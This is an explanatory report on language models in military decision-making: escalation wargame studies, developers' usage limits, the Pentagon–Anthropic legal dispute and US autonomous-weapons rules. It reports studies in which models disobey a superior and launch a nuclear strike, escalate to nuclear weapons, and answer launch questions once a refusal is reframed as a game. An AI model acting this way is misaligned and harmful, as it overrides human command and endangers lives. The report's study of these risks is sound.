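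| Model, neutral scenario | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 5.7% | 7.1% |

The last row matters most for military developers. It shows a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. A defence company that wants fewer refusals may remove some of that training, and would then have to check whether the model had also become less restrained. Rivera and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and warn that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive.

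Lamparth and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the same crisis they gave human experts. Depending on the model, they chose 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, and the oldest, GPT-3.5, came closest. All three were more inclined than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 recommended firing at Chinese vessels more often. The models also simulated debates within each team, but the simulated advisers almost never disagreed, so an officer who asked such a model for a second opinion would probably get the same one again. Describing all the advisers as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

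Newer models do not always show more restraint. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models in situations where being helpful conflicted with avoiding catastrophic harm. They found that better reasoning often increased the risk, and that the models could violate instructions and a superior's commands. In one example, a model launched a nuclear strike after its superior had refused permission. A requirement for human approval is therefore reliable only if something outside the model enforces it, such as code that keeps the weapon locked until approval arrives.

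In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games with more than 300 turns in total. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available.

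GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost all four games against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look safer. Military orders often come with deadlines, so testers would need to include them.

The rules of the game probably account for some of this aggression. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Some scenarios also included a warning to a player that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated may simply have been playing to win. No humans played the same game for comparison. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under identical rules, so the rules cannot explain everything. He also acknowledges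 that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with confidence.

Small changes to a test can also change its result. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which models made different decisions when the researchers reworded a crisis simulation or ran it again. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), researchers gave nine models a nuclear launch decision in different languages. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's response seems to depend so much on the framing that one test result is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real order.

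*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dilemmas between two parties. In 39 percent of cases, the models did not choose the action best for both parties together. In one dilemma, a defence minister must either limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Both countries do better if both limit the weapons than if both speed up, but each gains by speeding up, whatever the other does, much as each navy in the strait gains by dropping human approval. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. Across all 490 dilemmas of this type, Claude Opus 4.5 made the cooperative choice 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent.

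The models did better in dilemmas where disaster follows if neither side backs down, choosing well 77 percent of the time on average. In Payne's games, by contrast, no model ever made a concession. But Cobben and colleagues often counted one side backing down as just as good as both doing so, and each dilemma required only one decision, so the models had no earlier threats to carry out.

### Making models less aggressive

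In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users without technical skills can reduce escalation. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, and changed either its settings or its instructions.

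One change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Cutting it from 1 to almost 0 reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent, from 6.37 to 3.33, and made the runs more alike. The other change was to add fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57 percent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Adding a summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent.

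These small changes had large effects, but Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, with ten runs for each change. The simulated nations still escalated over the two weeks in every version. The same method can also increase escalation, since a commander who can add a sentence about de-escalation can delete it or ask for boldness instead.

They also did not measure whether the more restrained nations achieved their goals. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost because its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. Armed forces whose orchestrator lost exercises this way would be tempted to make it more aggressive. One way to ease this tension between restraint and winning is to change the situation instead of the model. Cobben and colleagues tried several such measures and found that mediation worked best, improving outcomes by up to 31 percent.

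### From text games to vehicles

All these studies put language models in the role of national leaders or their advisers. The models read descriptions of a crisis and picked from written options such as sanctions, blockades and nuclear strikes. The studies didn't test how models steer a boat, interpret camera images or act after losing contact with a commander. The results are most relevant to the models' tendencies in strategic decisions, and among military systems they apply best to an orchestrator, which also reads text and proposes plans. A vision-language-action model that outputs steering angles may have no such tendencies, but it could still start a conflict by colliding with a patrol vessel.

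The studies cover the other causes of escalation only partly or not at all. In the simulations by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, automated players took turns responding to each other, so neither side could gain by acting faster. A random number generator produced the simulated accidents in Payne's study, and none involved a sensor misidentifying something. Lamparth and colleagues' scenario included a weapon that misfired, but the weapon was protecting a carrier group with thousands of people on board, so the game did not test whether leaders take more risks when no crew is in danger.

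A more useful experiment would put two orchestrators from different developers in charge of simulated boats in the same strait. Researchers could add realistic recognition errors and delays, run thousands of patrols, and count how often a boat fires and how often the shooting spreads. They could then repeat the patrols with a human approval step on one side, on both sides and on neither. No published experiment of this kind has used foundation models that control vehicles.

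### Whether unmanned forces could prevent a war

Supporters argue that capable unmanned forces make war less likely. A country that could lose most of its navy in an hour has a reason to shoot first in a crisis, but it can wait if its force is spread across a thousand small boats along its coast. Such a force may also deter an invader by convincing it that it cannot win quickly. Ukraine's explosive boats helped drive Russian warships out of the western Black Sea, which shows that cheap unmanned vessels can hold back a much larger navy. But Russia had already invaded, so this doesn't show that such boats can prevent a war. They could also make a surprise attack cheaper.

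*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation, about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems. Some players switched their systems to autonomous mode to show resolve, and their speed then led to inadvertent escalation. The paper also concludes that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. One wargame can show how such a crisis might unfold, but not how likely it is.

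Wong and colleagues also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones. An attacker who kills soldiers can expect their government to retaliate, but one who destroys a few drones may hope it won't, because the loss is easier to absorb. When Iran shot down a US drone in 2019, the United States did not respond with a military strike.

A government could make its warning more credible by letting machines retaliate without human approval. Payne cites experimental work which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. If so, the government would gain deterrence by giving up the human decision that could stop an accident. In Payne's own games between language models, opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. That offers little support for such threats, although language models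 may not react to threats as people do.

Much of the deterrent value does not depend on giving up human control. A thousand scattered boats are hard to destroy in a first strike whether or not they need permission to fire. But if they need permission, an enemy who can jam their links may believe he can keep them from firing. A navy could let boats that lose contact attack only warships inside its own territorial waters, and announce this in advance. An invader would still face the boats, and a boat that lost contact in the disputed strait would hold its fire.

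## The limits that AI developers set on weapons use

Suppose a navy wants to build an orchestrator on a commercial language model, but the developer does not want the model to choose targets. The developer can forbid this in its usage policy or in the navy's contract. It can also train the model to refuse such requests. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch for forbidden uses and cut off the navy's access. It can also decline to sell to the navy at all.

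### Which limits survive delivery

How well these limits hold depends mostly on who has the model:

| Limit | Model on the developer's servers | Model on an isolated military computer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy or contract | The developer can look for breaches | The developer has to trust the customer | Only the licence applies, and the developer rarely knows who uses the model |
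| Trained refusals | The developer can maintain them | They stay as delivered, unless the customer can alter the model | Anyone can alter the model |
| Monitoring and cutting off access | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Choice of customers | At any time | Before each delivery | Only until release |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little control Anthropic has over Claude Gov, the version of Claude it made for national security agencies. The commercial version of Claude comes with software that monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. It therefore relies on the customer's promise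 to follow the usage policy and has no technical means of enforcing it.

A model on board a drone would be at least as hard for its developer to oversee, since nobody can monitor it in flight if the drone has no radio link.

Anthropic still has some leverage because it cannot update a delivered Claude model like ordinary software and has to supply a new one instead. A customer who broke the terms could keep the old model but might not get the next one. That would be a serious loss for a headquarters that wants the best available planning model, but it would matter less to an army whose self-driving trucks already work well enough.

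Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer cut off users who break its terms. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to stop the researchers. It could perhaps have sued an American defence contractor for the same breach.

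### What the large developers allow

OpenAI removed its general ban on military use from its policy in 2024. Later that year it agreed to work with Anduril on defending against drones. Some employees doubted that the technology would stay limited to defence, according to The Decoder. In April 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said he did not expect to help build an AI weapons platform "in the foreseeable future", but he would not rule it out.

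OpenAI's part in the Pentagon's orchestrator challenge shows how hard such a limit is to define. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times in February 2026, cites people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. They said it would not operate the swarm, control weapons or choose targets. But a diagram in one of the successful bids put OpenAI's software inside a box labelled "Orchestrator", although the same bid assigned the orchestration to NODA AI.

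OpenAI was also supplying only an open-weight model, through partners. A spokesperson said the company would ensure that any use was consistent with its policies, but with an open-weight model it would depend on its partners to follow them. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what people use the software for.

OpenAI made a separate agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026. The company said its models would run only in the cloud, which would keep them off most drones, and would not direct autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published ruled out directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, so the limit would loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy.

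Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. It dropped the promise in February 2025 and now refers more generally to human oversight and international law. Even without a written ban, it reportedly withdrew from the orchestrator challenge a year later, but nobody outside Google can rely on it to turn down another weapons project.

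SpaceX and xAI, which announced their merger in February 2026, have reportedly taken on the whole challenge, and the reports mention no limit like OpenAI's. The Decoder points out that Elon Musk, who runs both, signed a 2015 open letter warning against autonomous weapons. Meta changed its position in November 2024, when it opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors. In 2025 it began working with Anduril on headsets for soldiers.

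Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon are looser than its reputation might suggest. By January 2026, they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and these two limits led to the most serious dispute so far between an AI company and a government over military use.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

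For more than a year, the Pentagon did not appear to object to either limit. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in all contracts for AI services.

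Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

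Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing that they were "very close".

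### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The Pentagon had justified the measures only with a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had access to the model after delivery. It still argued that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a model before delivery, and that it could no longer trust the company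 after the company's criticism in the press. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought that the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts from managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during the war with Iran.

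On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to it afterwards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two pieces of evidence behind this holding, Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths, whatever Anthropic's motives. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

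The evidence about refusals seems rather weak. If the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as Lin's account of a similar incident suggests, it was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But a model trained to refuse some requests can refuse others by mistake, so the Pentagon's worry has some basis.

The two rulings also differ on the motive for the designation. The D.C. Circuit attributed it to the failed contract talks, while Lin attributed it to Anthropic's public statements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls these findings inconsistent.

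On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Such petitions rarely succeed, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant this one because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. By early December there was no public sign of a decision.

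For now, Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan website's account of a CNBC interview, quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". It also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Claude to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed.

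### What defence developers promise

Defence companies do not share the reluctance of some large developers. Collin Otis of Scout AI complained to TechCrunch that none of those developers was willing to run agents on one-way attack drones or missile systems. His company still builds on other companies' language models, but it has not said which ones.

Otis told TechCrunch that Scout AI had agreements for "very well known hyperscalers", meaning the largest cloud companies, to supply its base models. Wired had earlier reported that the large model in Scout AI's demonstration was an undisclosed open model with its restrictions removed. Both reports could be accurate, because some of the largest technology companies publish open-weight models and Scout AI may use different models for different purposes. Otis declined to say whether the company used any open-weight models, including Chinese ones.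 Scout AI plans to train its own model from scratch in the coming years, which would end its dependence on other companies' terms.

If a large provider supplied the base model for Scout AI's drones under contract, it may have agreed to the model's use in weapons or attached conditions that the public cannot see. If the base is an ordinary open-weight model, its maker may not know that a weapon uses it. In either case, because the base model's identity is secret, outside researchers can't check whether the weaknesses they have found in a particular model also apply to the drones.

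Scout AI lets its customers decide whether its munition drones wait for human confirmation. It has not said it would refuse to sell drones that act without it.

Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in 2025 that all of the company's weapons had a kill switch that let a human operator intervene. This puts a human on the loop, as long as the link to the weapon works. He also defends autonomy on moral grounds, arguing that a weapon that can tell a school bus from a tank is better than a land mine, which can't.

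Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, said in 2024 that neither Congress nor anyone else wanted fully autonomous weapons. He was describing what customers wanted, and they may change their minds. A binding commitment would state what the company will not build even if a government asks.

Helsing, a German company that makes the HX-2 attack drone, says it works for democracies and that a human stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions. It also says the HX-2 can search for and attack targets without a data link. If the human is only on the loop, they can't stop the drone once the link fails.

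None of the four companies is known to have published the figures outsiders would need to judge these promises, such as how often its software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank or how often operators reject its recommendations. Like the Pentagon, they could reply that detailed results would help an enemy. An independent tester could see the details and publish a summary, such as the overall error rate and whether the drone holds fire when it loses its link. The companies could also publish whether the drone holds fire themselves, but an enemy might learn from that when to jam.

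### Whether companies should decide lawful uses

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces fight, because voters can remove them and courts can overrule them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful uses.

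This argument is very strong when a supplier could intervene during an operation. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. An officer with 75 seconds to decide whether to fire on an approaching boat would not have time to make that call. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

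The argument is much weaker against limits that both sides know before they sign. A navy that buys a model without the right to use it in autonomous weapons can buy another one for that purpose. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. But if all the best developers refused the same use, or if one company's model were far better than the rest, developers' terms would amount to national policy set without a vote.

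Michael also described Anthropic's restrictions more broadly than the court did. He said on CNBC that the company's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, and that a supplier whose products weapons makers can't use is a risk to the supply chain. According to Lin, Anthropic had agreed to give up most of its restrictions and refused only two uses. Using Claude to check the code for a missile's fuel gauge would not obviously fall under either.

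"Lawful" is also a looser limit than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful. Anthropic said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The same could be true of target selection by a general-purpose model. Until Congress closes such gaps, an "all lawful uses" clause permits the uses that fall within them.

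Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design that would address much of the Pentagon's concern without forcing any company to sell. The state would control the rules, the records and final approval of any action, and would treat commercial models as replaceable parts. Before relying on a model, it would check whether the mission could continue if the supplier changed its policy or withdrew. Wei and Shu report no experiments, and models would be easier to replace in some systems than in others. An orchestrator could perhaps switch language models in a few weeks, but replacing the model that drives a truck would require new training and testing, possibly with tens of thousands of trials.

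One can accept the Pentagon's argument and still object to its response, since it could have simply ended the contract. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a logistics contractor that refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone could also count as a supply chain risk. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of leading AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professionals from debating the risks of AI. Such penalties may also leave the armed forces less informed, because an engineer who finds a flaw in a target-recognition model may hesitate to report it.

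### Whether a maker may refuse an unreliable use

Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposed limits came from knowing how Claude behaves and where it fails, and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise. This central argument does not depend on companies having better moral judgement than governments. Engineers routinely make this kind of technical judgement. If a manufacturer knows that a helicopter's rotor may crack above a certain load, few people would want a general to be able to order the manufacturer to certify the helicopter for a higher one.

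The evidence on target recognition and testing supports Anthropic's premise. No one has shown that a general model can reliably choose targets, and a developer has seen far more of its model's mistakes than a buyer has. The Pentagon independently tests every new Claude model before approving it, but these tests can't cover every situation in a war, which makes the developer's knowledge of its model's mistakes more valuable.

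Still, Anthropic knows more about Claude than about the weapon, and reliability depends on the whole system, including the cameras, the permitted area and the checks in ordinary code. A model that misidentifies one object in a thousand might be tolerable for shooting at missiles far out at sea but not for hunting tanks near a town. A refusal that covers every autonomous weapon does not account for such differences, though Anthropic could reply that it cannot check where the Pentagon uses the model.

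Anthropic's second reason for the limits is that dropping them would contradict its values and founding purpose. If the limit on weapons exists because models are unreliable, it should end once a model passes an agreed test. But if the objection is moral, no test result would settle it, and the Pentagon would be right to plan on never having Claude for weapons use.

Anthropic could strengthen its reliability argument by publishing how often Claude errs in relevant tests and what error rate it would accept. Lin reports the company's belief that Claude is not reliable enough but gives no such figures. With those figures, the Pentagon could challenge the tests or the threshold instead of taking the company's word.

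A refusal also doesn't make the weapon safer if the buyer turns to a less reliable model. A defence company can start from an open-weight model, whose maker has no say in how it is used, and a customer that wants no refusals may well prefer it. Publishing the evidence would still help, because testers could look for the same failures in the replacement.

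## National rules on autonomous weapons

When a contract allows all lawful uses of a model, the customer's own rules determine whether the model may choose targets. In the United States, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets conditions for developing and using autonomous weapons. It does not ban them or require a person to approve each attack. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

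### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after activation, even if an operator can override it (a "human on the loop"). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may search for possible targets, show them to the operator and choose when to fire.

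A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who orders drones to attack a particular tank column has therefore selected the targets. If he orders them to attack any T-72 they find, the drones select the targets.

Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". At UN talks in 2018, the US government explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement does not require manual control. A commander could meet this standard by deciding where, when and why to release a group of drones, without seeing any of the vehicles the drones attack. This flexibility makes the standard hard to breach, and it lets one policy cover both missile defence, where a human has seconds to decide, and a search for tanks,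 where a human may have minutes.

In the United States, most autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must approve the weapon at both reviews: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for either research or acquisition. They check, among other things, that the weapon will operate within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or request operator input if it cannot. Before fielding, they also check that a legal review is complete and that there is a plan to monitor changes in how and where troops use the weapon.

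Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jammers

The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. An unmanned boat in a disputed strait that fires on approaching craft could qualify if it is defending itself and an officer can stop it. But small craft usually have people aboard, and the directive does not specify how to treat crewed equipment. The three officials might therefore never review such a boat, even though it could start a conflict.

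The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define urgency. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is especially relevant to general-purpose models. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate and leaves such thresholds to the under secretary for research. It also relies heavily on the Pentagon's test office, which has since lost much of its staff.

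It is hard to tell how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. Human Rights Watch also wants the Pentagon to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs a review. A working group can advise on this, but only when part of the armed forces asks.

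### Three systems under the directive

Suppose an orchestrator only sends unarmed drones to look for vehicles. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones, so this use does not require senior review, no matter how freely the model plans. If the orchestrator passes what the drones find to artillery, it may become part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. That would still not require senior review, as long as a person decides which vehicles to attack.

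An order to destroy a target that a human has described is harder to classify. In Scout AI's demonstration, the order was to destroy the blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield. If the drone finds a truck and an operator confirms that it is the right one, the system is semi-autonomous and exempt. If nobody confirms it, the system's classification depends on who selected the truck. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group for engagement, and in this case the drone identified the truck from the commander's description.

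The Pentagon could still argue that the system is semi-autonomous. The directive classes some homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. A single truck that scouts have already seen beside an empty airfield is a similar case. If there are two blue trucks, the comparison fails because the software has to pick one. The directive does not specify how exact a description must be to count as a selection. This matters more with language models, because an officer can write anything from "the truck in this photograph" to "whatever is supplying that battery".

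An orchestrator can also turn a group of semi-autonomous weapons into an autonomous system. Suppose each attack drone can hit only the target it receives, and the orchestrator picks targets from a scout drone's sightings. The directive defines an operator as a person, so the orchestrator's choice does not count as an operator's selection. The whole system would then be autonomous and need a senior review, even if no drone would need one on its own.

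Drones that search an area and choose their own targets are the clearest example of weapons that need both reviews. Those that attack tanks need them even if an operator can call them off, because none of the exemptions for defence applies.

It is not entirely clear whether the directive requires a review of every weapon with a choice of settings, such as Scout AI's munition drones, which can either wait for human confirmation or attack any suitable target in an area. The directive requires a review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. But its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends the weapon to function, so an army that planned to use only the confirmation setting might claim the exemption. Commanders would then need approval before switching to the autonomous setting.

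Developers can also get quite far before any review. Formal development begins only after the preliminary design, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A prototype can therefore choose targets on a test range without senior approval. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, reports that the defense secretary has suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. An attack on a real enemy during such a test would also be operational use. The directive does not settle whether that attack needs approval, though the safer reading is that it does.

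### Whether retraining makes a new weapon

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not specify whether new parameters count as a new algorithm. A developer could argue that they don't, because the network's design and code stay the same. The directive also requires testers to confirm that algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so its drafters evidently expected frequent changes.

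But a trained network's behaviour comes mostly from its parameters. Two copies of the same network can behave like different programs if one has trained on highways and the other on tank hunting. The scope of the original approval would probably decide most cases:

| Change to an approved weapon's model | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| More training on the approved terrain and targets | Probably not |
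| Adding fuel trucks to a model approved for tanks | Probably, because the targets differ |
| Adapting a model approved for desert to cities | Probably, because the environment differs |
| Replacing the base model, with the same task | Unclear, because it depends on what "substantially" means |

An approval for "military vehicles in any terrain" would allow much more retraining than one for "tanks in open desert". Officials who want to avoid repeated reviews therefore have a reason to write broad approvals, even though these are the hardest to support with tests.

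Changes made after the first operational tests need further testing, even without a new review, to make sure that critical safety features still work. The directive organises part of this testing around "operating states". For a conventional drone, these might be searching, tracking and attacking, and engineers can list every permitted move from one to another. Retraining might change which objects the drone tracks without changing that list, so a test based only on the list would miss the change.

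### Changes in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy, a memo that Hegseth signed in January 2026, aimed to make the armed forces "AI-first". One of its seven main projects, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI. The strategy also called for the department to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which is reasonable for office work but leaves little time to retest a weapon. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is such a requirement, although under its text, the deputy secretary has the power to waive the senior review.

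In April, the Joint Staff approved new guidance on how the armed forces choose targets. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the guidance predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The guidance also says the speed of war and enemies' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

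The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is a stricter standard than the directive's. But a statement to the press does not bind future commanders, and the guidance describes possible future systems, so both the statement and the guidance could be accurate.

President Trump then ordered a revision of the directive itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. By early December there was no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text is the best available guide, although the Pentagon may have issued an update without announcing it.

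The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the update could bring a major policy change. The memorandum requires weapons that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but it does not repeat the phrase about human judgement. A drone that chose its own targets could meet this requirement if a general had authorised it to choose them.

Other parts of the memorandum might make approval harder for general models. It requires AI to be robust, which includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". The Pentagon's existing ethical principles, which the directive applies to weapons, call for testing within "explicit, well-defined uses". A model that accepts almost any order already fits that requirement poorly, and having to work in unforeseen conditions as well would be harder still.

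Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only an update. One helpful change, suggested by the case of the blue truck, could be for the directive to state that a written description counts as selecting a target only if a person has seen the object it refers to.

Other rules changed without a revision of the directive. In September, Hegseth ordered officials to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who approve such weapons must also issue temporary approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk. Faster approval makes more sense for weapons that shoot down drones than for weapons that attack tanks, because delays also endanger troops and drones have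 no crew.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command and its critics

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to give the command "service-like authorities", so that it could buy equipment as well as direct its use. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command and testing faster ways to connect troops with manufacturers. Hegseth argues that Ukraine has succeeded because it can adapt, and that a slow purchasing system prevents adaptation.

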